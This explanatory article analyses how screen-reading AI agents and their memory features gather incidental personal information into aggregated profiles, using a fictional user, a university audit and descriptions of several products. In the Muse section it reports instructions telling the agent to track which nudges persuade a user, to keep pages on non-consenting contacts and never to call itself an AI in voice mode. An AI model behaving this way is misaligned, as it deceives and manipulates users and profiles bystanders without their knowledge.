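# Agents that read personal screens and the risk of aggregated personal profiles

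## What screen-reading agents are and what counts as a profile

A screen-reading agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by observing and operating the display of a computer, phone or browser. It clicks, types and scrolls through the pages a person would use, such as an inbox, a calendar, a bank's website or a chat. A browser agent does this inside a web browser, often with the user's accounts already logged in. Because these agents work through pages that organisations built for people, they need no special connection to a hospital's booking system or a pharmacy's database, but they also take in whatever else those pages show. Over weeks of small tasks, this extra information can add up to a detailed record that nobody asked for, covering both the user and the people around them.

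Many people had taken up personal agents by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched Dots, a rival to Meta's existing agent, Muse, on September 29, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls Dots "always-on agents", and the Japanese edition of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says each Dot has a dedicated cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Both products can access emails, logins and calendar events, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026), and some agents also report phone notifications. People use these agents to make dinner reservations, plan trips and manage overfull inboxes, according to Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). Agents do some of that work through direct connections between apps, with no screen involved, and the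 rest through pages on a screen.

### The agent loop

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe the same basic mechanism. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, the developer's program sends the model a task in plain language, and the model returns one or more actions, such as clicking or typing. The program carries them out in order, captures the updated screen and sends the image to the model. This repeats until the model returns no more actions, and its last output is the final answer. Google's *Computer use* describes a request that contains the user's prompt and a screenshot of the current screen.

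To move a calendar entry, for instance, the program first sends a picture of the calendar to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model returns the coordinates of the entry. The program clicks there and sends a picture of the opened entry. The model returns the new time as text to type, then a click on the save button, then a request for a third picture to check the result. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* notes that the model never connects to the computer directly. A separate program takes the pictures and presses the keys, so it has to send the pictures to wherever the model runs.

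*Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, describes each step with four symbols: $g$ for the user's goal, $o_t$ for what the agent observes at step $t$, $m_t$ for the context or memory it retains, and $a_t$ for the next action. With $\pi$ standing for the model,

$$a_t = \pi(g, o_t, m_t).$$

The user writes only $g$. $o_t$ can include everything on the display at that moment, whether or not the task needs it, and $m_t$ carries earlier observations forward, even within a single task. Anthropic's sample code adds every result, including screenshots, to the message history and sends that history back to the model on the next round. At the tenth step, the model may therefore still have the first screen in its input unless the developer trims the history. $m_t$ also includes memory in the stricter sense, meaning records an agent keeps from past sessions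 and later puts back into the model's input.

### Four things an agent may read

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) points out that screenshots are the most general input because most applications have a graphical interface. Only a screenshot shows photographs, layout and text drawn as an image. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* lists embedded video and remote-desktop windows among the content for which an agent must rely on images. On a desktop, a screenshot also captures whatever surrounds the task. Anthropic's desktop tool captures the full display, and its zoom function lets the model read small text such as file names in a sidebar or browser tab titles. OpenAI recommends sending screenshots at their original resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this makes clicks more accurate. Images that sharp usually also make the text in neighboring windows readable.

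The accessibility tree is the structured list of interface elements and their text that an operating system or browser offers to assistive software, such as the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. It includes each element's name and role (a button labelled "Search"), which a screenshot shows only as shapes. Anthropic's browser tool returns visible elements by default, and one setting adds the elements outside the visible area. An agent can therefore read last month's messages in a chat in one reading if the page has loaded them, while a person would have to scroll up. A tree often takes less processing than a picture, and Anthropic advises reading it first.

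The tree is derived from the page's code, which includes the HTML that a site sends and the DOM, the live structure a browser builds from it. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark for agents in business software, describes DOM access as providing "semantic information beyond pixels". This can include link addresses, hidden form fields and labels that never appear on the display. For example, the address behind a "View results" button may contain a patient number. Raw code is long, so developers often condense it, sometimes with a second model that then receives the page as well. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on Salesforce's business software, includes a sample of condensed text from a setup page, with a button labelled "3 new notifications" among the menus and search boxes. Anthropic's browser tool also has two optional functions, both off by default. One runs code inside a page, with access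 to the page's cookies, and the other lists the page's network requests, whose addresses often contain secrets such as access tokens.

A log of clicks and keystrokes adds the order and timing of actions to what screenshots show. It also contains any password the agent typed, which a screenshot would show only as a row of dots. The agent produces this log automatically, because every action the model returns is already a line of text. If a product also records the user's own input, that recording would reveal more, since it would include text the user deleted before sending a message.

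Incidental exposure occurs when an agent receives personal information only because it was on the screen, not because the task needed it. For example, in Anthropic's browser tool, the text returned after an action can include the title and address of every open tab, so an agent working on a pharmacy's site may also receive the title of a tab about divorce law.

### One user, one week

Teresa Lund is a fictional user who has two children and shares their costs with her former husband. She gives a browser agent four tasks in one week of November.

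| Task | What the task needed | What else the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: move Thursday's hospital appointment from 9:00 to 11:30 in the calendar | The entry and Thursday's free hours | The same entry every third Thursday until March, with the note "day unit, level 3"; the name of the children's school |
| Tuesday: order a refill from the pharmacy | The item and the order button | The drug's use, against nausea; Teresa's full name, address and date of birth; two older prescriptions |
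| Wednesday: ask her sister Karin to collect the children on Thursday | Karin's chat and the wording | Earlier messages in which Karin writes that she has lost her job and has not told her husband |
| Saturday: enter the month's bills in the budget spreadsheet | The November column | A lower salary from December; a row for hospital parking; the former husband's name on the list of people with access |

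No illness appears by name on any of the screens. Each page shows Teresa what its designers meant her to see. Karin is a bystander, someone who does not use the agent but whose information it handles. She has no setting to change and probably does not know that an agent read her messages.

### What counts as a profile

A profile is a set of stated or inferred facts about one person, linked together and kept for later use. If the program deletes its screenshot of the pharmacy page once the order has gone through, no profile remains, even though the screenshot held facts about Teresa. A folder of a thousand old screenshots is harder to classify, because the facts in it aren't linked, at least until somebody searches it for her name. Since a vision-language model can read the screenshots, a single question may be enough to turn the folder into a profile, so it seems prudent to treat a searchable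 store as a potential profile. Inferred attributes, which a model concludes from other evidence without anyone having shown or stated them, belong to the profile as much as stated ones do, and so do mistaken attributes.

Sometimes the user wants the profile. Teresa might tell the agent to remember that she pays her bills on the 28th and that her son cannot eat nuts, so she would know what the profile contains.

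Other profiles exist because a provider designed the product to build them. In its Japanese announcement, OpenAI tells customers that the longer they work with a Dot, the more it learns about their preferences, their way of thinking and the quality of work they expect. A customer may welcome this but still have little idea which facts the agent has learned.

An agent can also create a profile that nobody intended. Suppose it saves one short note after each of Teresa's tasks so that the next one goes faster: hospital every third Thursday, reorders anti-nausea tablets, sister collects the children on hospital days, income falls in December. Each note has a sensible use, but together they form a health and financial record that neither Teresa nor the provider asked for. Inadvertent profiling means forming a profile in this way, as a by-product of other tasks. Data protection law has a separate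 definition of profiling, based on the automated evaluation of a person.

Real products don't always fit neatly into one of these cases. A memory feature designed to hold travel preferences can also fill up with records of Teresa's hospital visits. The useful test is whether anyone asked for these particular facts about her, and switching the feature on counts only weakly as asking.

### Aggregation

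Facts that are harmless on their own can harm a person when somebody combines them. The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2006) called this problem aggregation in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, which sorts privacy problems by what happens to information as people collect, process and spread it. Solove (2011) gives an example in *The Nothing-to-Hide Argument*. Buying a book about cancer shows little more than an interest in the disease, and people buy wigs for many reasons. But an observer who knows that the same person bought both can infer that the buyer has cancer and is undergoing chemotherapy.

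Teresa's week has the same structure. Regular visits to a day unit, anti-nausea tablets, childcare on the same days and a falling salary together suggest chemotherapy. The inference could be wrong, because hospitals also give regular infusions for arthritis and bowel disease, and the tablets may be for migraine. Solove treats this as a separate problem, which he calls distortion. His example is a novelist who buys books on making methamphetamine to research a character, and whose purchases suggest that he is building a drug lab. A profile can therefore harm Teresa whether or not it is accurate.

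Solove was writing about governments that gather data on purpose, so his argument applies to a helpful agent only by analogy. The part that applies best is his account of how privacy erodes, which fits an agent's week of errands better than it fits a wiretap. He compares the erosion to gradual pollution, in which many small acts by different actors can do more damage than one large spill.

American courts have only occasionally accepted this idea. In *Against Privacy Essentialism*, Solove (2026) cites *Reporters Committee* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court found a privacy interest in compiled criminal histories even though the underlying records were public and scattered across courthouses and police stations. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Court extended constitutional protection to long-term location data, partly because a full record of someone's movements reveals family, political, religious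 and sexual associations. In *TransUnion* (2021), however, the Court denied standing to people whom a credit agency had falsely labelled as terrorists, because the agency had not yet disclosed their reports to anyone. Solove considers this a harm that the Court overlooked. An inadvertent profile can also go undisclosed for a long time.

María Angel and Ryan Calo object that Solove's wider approach groups privacy problems by family resemblance and so has no firm test for what belongs. Solove replies that narrow definitions do more damage, since courts then dismiss problems that do not fit. This dispute has little bearing on aggregation, because the harm to Teresa is the same however a court classifies it. But the idea of aggregation lacks a rule for telling proper uses of combined facts, such as a good doctor's, from improper ones.

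### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). The theory holds that an information flow is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. Secrecy or sensitivity alone does not determine whether a flow is proper. Describing a flow requires five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the condition of transmission, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Changing any one of them can make a proper flow improper.

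When Teresa orders Tuesday's refill without an agent, the pharmacy is the sender, she is both recipient and subject, the type of information is a prescription, and the condition is confidentiality. The pharmacy shows her the record so that she can reorder. With an agent, the page also reaches the agent and, because the model usually runs on a company's servers, that company. The nearest familiar case is a neighbour who collects the medicine and sees the label. People accept this on the understanding that the neighbour will not write the label down. By this comparison, the flow is proper as long as the drug's name is used only to place the order.

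Now suppose the agent kept the name. On Saturday it finds an unexplained pharmacy payment in the budget spreadsheet, which Teresa's former husband can open, and labels the payment with the drug. The subject and the type of information are the same as on Tuesday, but the sender is now the agent, the recipient is a man Teresa may one day argue with about custody, and the information is no longer shared in confidence. This flow breaks the norm under which the pharmacy showed her the page, even though no attacker took part and every statement in the spreadsheet is true.

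The theory is weaker where norms have not settled, and there is no custom yet for what a software agent may retain. Nissenbaum suggests comparing a new practice with the one it replaces, then asking whether it serves the purposes of the setting. The answer is fairly clear in health care, because patients who expect a prescription to turn up later in a family spreadsheet have a reason to hide things from their pharmacist, but it is less clear for a calendar.

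Aggregation adds a difficulty, because each of Teresa's four flows might be acceptable on its own. None of the hospital, the pharmacy or Karin told the agent that Teresa is having chemotherapy. The agent inferred it, producing a new type of information that had no sender until then. Once the agent writes this conclusion into memory, the agent becomes the sender of a health fact to every later task that uses the memory, and each of those flows needs its own norm to justify it.

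## What agents capture from the screen and where it goes

During Teresa's refill on Tuesday, the agent looked at the pharmacy's website perhaps a dozen times. Each time, it captured a single image of the display, called a frame, which went to the model and usually into storage as well. What a frame contains and where it goes depend mainly on where the browser runs.

### One frame, from display to deletion

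Suppose the agent works on Teresa's own Mac. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes one ChatGPT plugin that operates desktop apps once the Mac's owner grants screen-recording and accessibility permissions, and another that works in the user's regular Chrome browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. A screenshot of the whole display would include the order button, which the task needs, along with Teresa's address, her date of birth, two older prescriptions and the titles of her other tabs. If Karin wrote at that moment, a notification would add her name and the first line of her message. An open chat window would add a list of contact names. Adverts can be revealing too, because advertising networks often choose them from a person's earlier browsing, so a banner for wigs would expose the model to something a network had already guessed about her.

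The model runs on the provider's servers and receives the whole image, so everything visible in it leaves the computer. OpenAI also offers a narrower capture called an Appshot, which a user takes by pressing both Command keys. It attaches only the front window to a chat, but it also includes any text the app makes available, which may be more than the window shows.

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since replaced with ChatGPT Work, instead ran a virtual browser in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, its screenshots captured only the window in which the task was active, so they would not have included Karin's notification or Teresa's own tabs. The pharmacy's page, however, would have gone directly to the cloud browser without first appearing in Teresa's own browser.

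On August 25, 2026, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser became able to use some signed-in sites for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) suggest using it to check the cost of X-rays and blood tests through an insurance portal. The user types the password on a login screen, and OpenAI says the model never sees it. Similarly, ChatGPT agent stopped taking screenshots while the user controlled the browser, but it resumed when the user handed back control and the account's contents came into view. In the newer product, the session may also stay signed in, so a later task could open Teresa's pharmacy account without asking her again.

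OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent's screenshots in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, then removed them from its systems within 90 days. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* gives 30 days for deleted ordinary chats, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. The consultancy DataNorth's *ChatGPT Data Privacy* lists 90 days for text, screenshots and session data from the current cloud browser, which matches the older product but is a second-hand figure. In each case the period starts only when the user deletes the chat, so Tuesday's screenshot has no deletion date if Teresa never deletes hers.

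OpenAI allowed a limited number of authorised employees and outside service providers to open ChatGPT agent content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse, answer support requests, handle legal matters or improve its models. Users could opt out of having their content used to improve models, and OpenAI excluded business customers' data from training by default. It also logged each time its staff opened user content. The logs it offered employers included conversations in which an employee gave the agent a task but left out the agent's individual actions, so an auditor could read the request without learning which pages the agent had opened.

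### Why incidental exposure is the normal case

The agent needed to see only an item and a button for Tuesday's task. The rest of the frame was incidental exposure, including Teresa's date of birth and the full text of Karin's notification.

Agents capture more than the task requires on almost every task because they must read a page before they can act on it. An agent reordering a prescription, for example, cannot tell the order button from a row of old prescriptions until it has read the page. If clicking the button brings up an error message, the agent needs several more screenshots. The pharmacy also designs its account page for customers, who may want to see their whole history, and has no reason to make a version with only one item and one button.

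A program that masks parts of a screenshot before sending it can keep those details from the provider, but it has to read them first to decide what to hide. Rules that exclude whole websites are simpler but leave gaps. Recall, a Windows feature that stores pictures of the screen, lets users list sites to leave out. Microsoft warns that it detects a listed site only in the foreground or the current tab, and that parts of the site can still appear through embedded content, the browser's history or a background tab. Teresa could exclude the hospital's website and still find the hospital's name in her snapshots.

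A direct connection to an app can avoid much of this exposure if the app lets a program request a single calendar entry and returns nothing else. Many pharmacies and clinics offer no such connection, which is why people use screen-reading agents. For those tasks, the risk in practice depends on how much of the extra information a product keeps.

### Three designs for continuous capture

An agent that captures the screen only during a task records a few minutes of Teresa's day. Other products record in the background for as long as Teresa leaves them on, so that she can later search her past activity or refer to it without explaining it again. Microsoft and OpenAI have built three such products, which differ in what they record and where they analyze it.

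| | Recall | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and system | Microsoft, Windows | OpenAI, macOS | OpenAI, macOS |
| What it records | Images of the screen | Images of the screen | Clicks, typing, shortcuts, app switches and accessibility information |
| Place of analysis | The user's computer | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's servers |
| Life of the raw record | Until storage runs out, unless an administrator sets a limit | 6 hours | Up to 48 hours |
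| What remains | Encrypted images and a search index | Unencrypted text | Unencrypted text |

Microsoft's Recall takes a snapshot at intervals whenever the screen has changed since the last one. It arranges the snapshots in a timeline that users can search in ordinary language. Recall analyzes the snapshots on the user's computer, and Microsoft says that it neither receives them nor can view them. Recall encrypts the snapshots and their index. Users must set up face or fingerprint recognition in Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, and confirm their identity through it. Recall saves nothing until the user opts in. A filter, on by default, is meant to detect potentially sensitive information and stop Recall from saving snapshots that contain it.

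This design lets a large archive build up on the computer. Recall may use 25 GB on a computer with 256 GB of storage, and 150 GB on one with a terabyte or more. Administrators of business and school computers can limit how long snapshots are kept to 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. Without a limit, Recall deletes snapshots only when the space is full, starting with the oldest. In the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, users can export their snapshots to other companies' apps, once or continuously. Keeping the archive on the computer means the provider doesn't receive it, but someone with access to the machine could still extract the data.

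OpenAI released Chronicle in April 2026 as an opt-in preview for Pro plan users of Codex, its coding agent. The program saved screen captures in a temporary folder on the Mac. It periodically started a short-lived Codex session, which could process selected frames, text extracted from them, timing information and local file paths. A path alone can reveal personal information, for example if it includes a folder named "custody hearing". OpenAI's servers did the processing and returned a summary, which Chronicle saved on the Mac as a plain text file. The program deleted captures older than six hours but, according to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, only while it was running.

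OpenAI said it did not keep the screenshots after processing unless the law required it, and did not train models on them. The summaries had weaker protection. Codex could include a relevant memory in a later session, and OpenAI could then use the memory's contents to improve its models if the user's settings allowed it. OpenAI might therefore train on a fact taken from a screenshot, even though it said it did not train on the screenshot itself. OpenAI also warned that other programs on the Mac could read the memory files.

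OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History on August 13, 2026. Computer History records user actions, such as clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, along with information that apps expose through the Mac's accessibility system. *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt the feature rather than renaming it, and that the new version takes no screenshots, needs no screen-recording permission and always excludes private browsing. Users choose which apps and websites to include, and can pause the recording or erase the last ten minutes, the last hour, the last day or everything.

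Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, calls the move away from images a deliberate correction. In one respect it clearly is, since the record no longer includes photographs, faces in a video call or adverts drawn as pictures. It probably also leaves out open windows that nobody touches. If Teresa ignores Karin's notification, there may be no event to store. However, the accessibility information can still contain text that other people wrote.

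However, the record now includes typed text, possibly including text that the user deletes before sending. Teresa might write a sentence about her treatment in a message to her former husband, then delete it. Chronicle would have recorded that sentence only if it captured the screen during those few seconds. Computer History may keep it in an event file for up to 48 hours, eight times as long as Chronicle kept its images, and OpenAI's servers may process it in the meantime. People also type things they would not leave open on a screen, such as a search for a symptom. The change probably exposes less of other people's information incidentally, but more of what the user writes.

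The later steps have changed little. OpenAI's servers still turn the raw record into summaries, which stay on the Mac as unencrypted text until the user deletes them. Tarre reports that when ChatGPT uses a memory in a later chat, the input can include interaction events as well as the summary, and OpenAI may train on the chat if the user's settings permit it. OpenAI advises users to consider pausing the feature or excluding apps that contain sensitive health, financial or personal information, and to turn it off during conversations unless the other people have expressly agreed. Karin's protection therefore depends on Teresa remembering to change these settings.

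OpenAI launched Chronicle without the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and launched Computer History without those countries or the rest of the EEA. On August 20, a week after the Computer History launch, OpenAI opened it to Pro users in the region, still off by default. Dots also launched without Pro users there. Data protection law is a likely reason for the delays, but the Computer History delay was so short that OpenAI probably didn't redesign the feature for Europe.

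### The UC Davis audit

Nearly everything known about how these three products store and process data comes from the companies that sell them, but there is independent evidence about browser assistants. For *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) intercepted the traffic between a laptop and the internet while they used AI assistants that people install as extensions in Google's Chrome browser. The team, led from the University of California, Davis, released a first version in March 2025 that covered ten assistants. The final version, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium that August, covered nine: Monica, Sider, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, Harpa, TinaMind and Copilot (an extension called "Copilot: AI Assistant", which had about 30,000 installations). The detailed results below are from the March version.

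UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?* tested the assistants on ten public websites, among them CNN and Wikipedia, and on ten that the researchers logged in to with their own accounts, including a university health portal, Gmail, Facebook and the bank Chase. On each site, the researchers asked the assistant for a summary and then asked about something on the page. Harpa collected the full page code on all 20 sites, and Merlin, MaxAI, ChatGPT for Google and Monica also extracted page content on every site. Only Merlin collected what the user had entered in forms, including a social security number on a tax refund page. TinaMind took only the part of the page in view. According to the university's own account of the study, the amount of data collected had little to do with the question asked. Some extensions sent the entire text of a medical record in response to a simple query about it.

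The assistants gave incomplete answers about Netflix, Tinder and Chase. Vekaria and colleagues attribute this to a technical gap rather than caution, since the extensions missed parts of those pages that the sites build in a separate layer of code. Perplexity protected users more deliberately by sending only the page's address to its own server, which then fetched the page without the user's login and so received nothing private. Wiseone, the tenth assistant in the March version, asked for consent on each new website.

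Merlin sent the user's raw queries to Google Analytics, which measures website use, and Harpa and MaxAI sent page addresses to Mixpanel, an analytics company. Harpa did this despite stating on its Chrome store page that it did not collect user data. Harpa and Copilot stored the full chat history in the browser and sent it with new queries.

For the second part of the audit, the team invented a rich man from southern California, born in 1989, who loved horses. In the search test, they gave the assistants five facts about him, in sentences such as "I live in Beverly Hills", and asked yes-or-no questions about his location, age, gender, wealth and interests. They repeated the questions in a new tab and asked for three holiday activities, to see whether riding or polo came up. In other tests, instead of stating the facts, they only visited ten web pages that hinted at them, with or without asking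 for summaries. In a control run, they asked only the questions. The table leaves out answers that an assistant also gave in its control run, except in the first two columns of results.

| Assistant | Recognised after the searches | Recognised again in a new tab | Recognised from web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Google | All five | All five | None |
| Copilot | All five | All five | Location, interests |
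| Monica | All five | All five | None |
| Sider | All five | All five | Location |
| Merlin | All five | Age, gender, interests | Interests |
| MaxAI | All but gender | None | Age, interests |
| Harpa | All five | None | Interests |
| Perplexity, TinaMind | None | None | None |

These results are stronger evidence of memory than of inference. In the search test, the team had told the assistants most of the answers, so a correct reply mainly showed that an assistant had stored a fact and could retrieve it. No assistant recognised the man's gender or wealth from web pages alone. The correct answer to every question was also "yes", which favours an assistant that tends to agree. Monica and Sider said yes to the questions about age and horses even in the control run, and Vekaria and colleagues suggest they may have treated the questions themselves as hints. It is still important that four assistants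 carried all five facts into a new tab, because a user who closes one page and opens another would probably expect the assistant to start without them.

The products have changed considerably since early 2025. The audit covered only extensions, and BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* notes that complete AI browsers such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet came out after the study ended. Atlas had a separate setting for whether OpenAI could train models on the pages a user visited, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*. It is already gone, as OpenAI scheduled it to stop working on August 9, 2026, when the company moved browsing into ChatGPT and Codex. On August 31, OpenAI extended its own browser extension from Chrome to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi.

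The audit's figures for individual assistants may therefore be out of date, but the reason for the collection has become stronger. The assistants of 2025 mostly answered questions about a page, and Perplexity could do that for a public page without the user's login. An agent that orders Teresa's refill has to work inside her account, because without a login it would get only the pharmacy's sign-in screen.

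## How memory turns observations into a standing profile

The model retains nothing from Monday's session when Tuesday's begins, so any information the agent has on Tuesday about Teresa's hospital visits comes from its memory. *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) describes how commercial chatbot applications select summaries of earlier exchanges and place them next to the new prompt, without changing the model. A profile of Teresa is therefore ordinary text in a file or database, and several of the steps that handle this text can combine separate observations.

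### The memory cycle

Let $h_k$ be the full record of task $k$, including the conversation, the screenshots and the agent's actions, and let $M_k$ be the memory store after that task. Many systems then work roughly like this:

$$M_k = \mathrm{merge}\big(M_{k-1},\ \mathrm{extract}(h_k)\big), \qquad m = \mathrm{retrieve}(M_k,\ g)$$

Here $g$ is the goal of the next task, and $m$ is the remembered text included with it in the model's input. Extraction means selecting what to keep and putting it into words.

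ChatGPT's saved memories, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user typing "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that since April 2025 a background process has also picked out useful context from past chats without a request. The material can include files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The usual test for keeping a fact is whether it will help later. Sensitive facts can easily pass that test, as Teresa's hospital dates do, so a system that selects for usefulness will tend to keep them too.

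The wording of a memory also affects how much it reveals. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, Willison (2024) found that the model had a tool called "bio", and that whatever it wrote there appeared in later conversations. A model writing such a note can easily turn an event into a trait. "Moved an appointment at the day unit" becomes "attends a day unit", which is more useful next month and reveals more about Teresa. According to *Memories*, OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, the agent waits until a session has been idle for a while, then extracts what is useful and removes secrets from the text. In a programming tool, "secrets" probably means passwords and access keys, so a diagnosis would not be removed.

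Merging combines the new note with older ones. Codex lets developers choose one model to extract notes from each session and another to consolidate them across all sessions. The consolidating model processes Monday's and Tuesday's notes together, although no single page Teresa opened contained the information from both.

Retrieval can combine notes into a profile even if they are stored separately. ChatGPT searches for relevant context when doing so is likely to improve an answer. Meta's Muse Wonder models, released on October 12, have a similar function called Active Memory, according to The Rundown's *Muse Wonder* (2026). If Teresa asks whether she can take the children skiing in February, the relevant notes are her hospital dates, childcare arrangements and lower salary, so a harmless question brings together most of her profile.

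The program then places those notes in the model's input, alongside the task and the current screen. Unless a note is labeled, the model can't reliably tell whether it records something Teresa stated or a guess from an earlier session. The new task's record $h_k$ now also includes the retrieved notes. If the next extraction treats them as new evidence, a guess can be saved to memory again and appear to be confirmed. A careful developer would exclude retrieved text from extraction.

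Deletion, the last step, removes entries from $M_k$. It leaves $h_k$ alone unless the product deletes that separately.

### How one entry changes over a week

Suppose Teresa's agent keeps a single entry about her and rewrites it after each task.

| After | The entry | What the rewrite changed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Moved Thursday's hospital appointment to 11:30. Repeats every third Thursday until March, day unit. | |
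| Tuesday | Goes to a hospital day unit every third Thursday until March. Takes anti-nausea tablets. | An errand became a habit, and the pharmacy's information joined the calendar's |
| Wednesday | Has hospital treatment every third Thursday until March, with anti-nausea tablets. Sister Karin is out of work and collects the children. | "Appointment" became "treatment", and Karin's news lost the remark that her husband does not know |
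| Saturday | In chemotherapy until March, on lower pay from December. Karin is free on weekdays for childcare. | A guess replaced the evidence for it |

Each version is more convenient than the one before. With Saturday's entry, the agent could turn down a Thursday meeting without asking Teresa. But a reader of that entry can no longer tell that the tablets might be for migraine, or that Karin wrote in confidence. In contextual integrity terms, the merge kept the information but dropped the condition on which Karin shared it.

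The entry changes again as time passes. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT revises the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This helps with travel because the older system might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who had flown home. In April, the same process would change Teresa's entry to "had chemotherapy last winter". Her calendar entries would have ended by then, but the profile would keep the information as medical history.

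### Four forms of memory

| Form | What it looks like | How observations come together | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | A list of short, separate sentences | The model retrieves several at once | Each item |
| Summary of past chats | A running text that a model rewrites | The model combines them as it rewrites | The summary, which may leave things out |
| Linked notes | Short notes with pointers to related notes | One note leads to the next | The notes and links, if the product shows them |
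| Files about people | A page for each person | The name gathers everything about that person | The files, if the user knows where they are |

Saved facts are the easiest to supervise, since Teresa can read the list and remove a line. OpenAI moved away from relying on them because the entries went stale and the list missed anything nobody had thought to save. A summary solves both problems, but each sentence in it may draw on a dozen chats, so there is often no single line to remove.

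With linked notes, the pharmacy note might point to the hospital note because both concern Teresa's health, and the hospital note might point to the note about Karin because both concern Thursdays. A model that follows these two links has the evidence for a diagnosis, even if no note contains one.

A file about a person is already a profile, so an agent doesn't need to search or follow a chain of links to assemble one. Products can also mix these forms of memory. For example, Codex's memory folder contains summaries, lasting entries, recent inputs and supporting evidence from earlier sessions.

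### Muse's files on users and their contacts

The best-documented example of an agent that keeps files about people is Muse, which Meta launched on September 8, 2026, and which had about 4 million users a month later. Each Muse runs on a virtual machine, a separate computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser, and also reads email and other services through direct connections. Users can open the agent's working files on that machine, including its instructions, which TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analyzed. The instructions are good evidence of what Meta designed Muse to do, but weaker evidence of how fully or accurately it does so for any one user. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings.

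Every hour, Muse updates its pages on the user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages record how the user and a contact met, their shared interests and past arguments, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), citing WIRED, also describes hourly updates, covering relationships, personal history and ways to strengthen connections.

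Meta told TIME that Muse remembers what matters most to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be a helpful assistant. This is a fair description of a user telling Muse about a friend, but a poor one of Muse reading an inbox. Teresa would choose only to connect her messages, but doing so would also share the news that Karin lost her job. Muse would then create a page about Karin even though she doesn't use it, and Meta's reply does not address her consent.

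The instructions also direct Muse to infer goals that users "have not said out loud", which Meta treats as a central purpose of the product. *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post by Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta from Scale AI, arguing that most people never say what they want. Wang's examples include opening a bakery, eating healthier food and overcoming social anxiety. An agent that correctly infers that a user wants to overcome social anxiety has also recorded something close to a health condition.

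Muse keeps notes on which prompts work on a particular user. One of its internal examples reads "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". The example is a model for Muse to imitate and doesn't describe a real person, but a note like this is an unusual kind of personal information because it records how to influence someone. Teresa might welcome a well-timed reminder about her tablets. Meta could benefit too, as its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is quoted by Reece as expecting to profit from Muse through "a small fee from transactions". In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) says that Muse does not share conversations or the data on a user's machine with the company's advertising systems, but this promise doesn't cover Muse itself nudging a user towards a purchase.

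Each night, Muse analyzes the day's conversations with the user. Its instructions also tell it to "strengthen your relationship" by picking up inside jokes and memorable phrases, and never to call itself an AI in voice mode. People who feel they are talking to a companion may confide more, which would give Muse more personal information to analyze. Asked about these practices, Meta gave the same general answer about being a helpful assistant.

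Some of what Muse learns leaves the user's machine. According to the instructions, Muse agents on many machines "teach each other through shared lessons", for example about when nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta replied that it uses de-identified lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one machine to another. The two accounts differ on how the lessons are shared, but in both, something Muse learned from a user's behaviour reaches Meta. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, calls the machine the "system of record" for a user's data and says that limited data leaves it to run the model and for telemetry (reports on how the system is working).

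The more detailed a lesson is, the more it reveals. "Short reminders work better in the evening" could describe millions of people, but a lesson about helping a divorced mother plan a budget around chemotherapy would describe far fewer, even without Teresa's name. Meta has promised an option, due later in 2026, to encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds, but it was not yet available when TIME published its analysis in October.

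### The case for broad memory

The main argument for letting an agent remember widely is that people dislike repeating themselves and get better help when they don't have to. *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (Axios, 2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company built memory "to give ChatGPT a sense of who you are". In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. ChatGPT returns a general checklist of compatible parts without memory, but recommends a specific trigger when it has the user's camera, housing and lights on record. In Meta's example, Muse recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending invitations to a dinner party.

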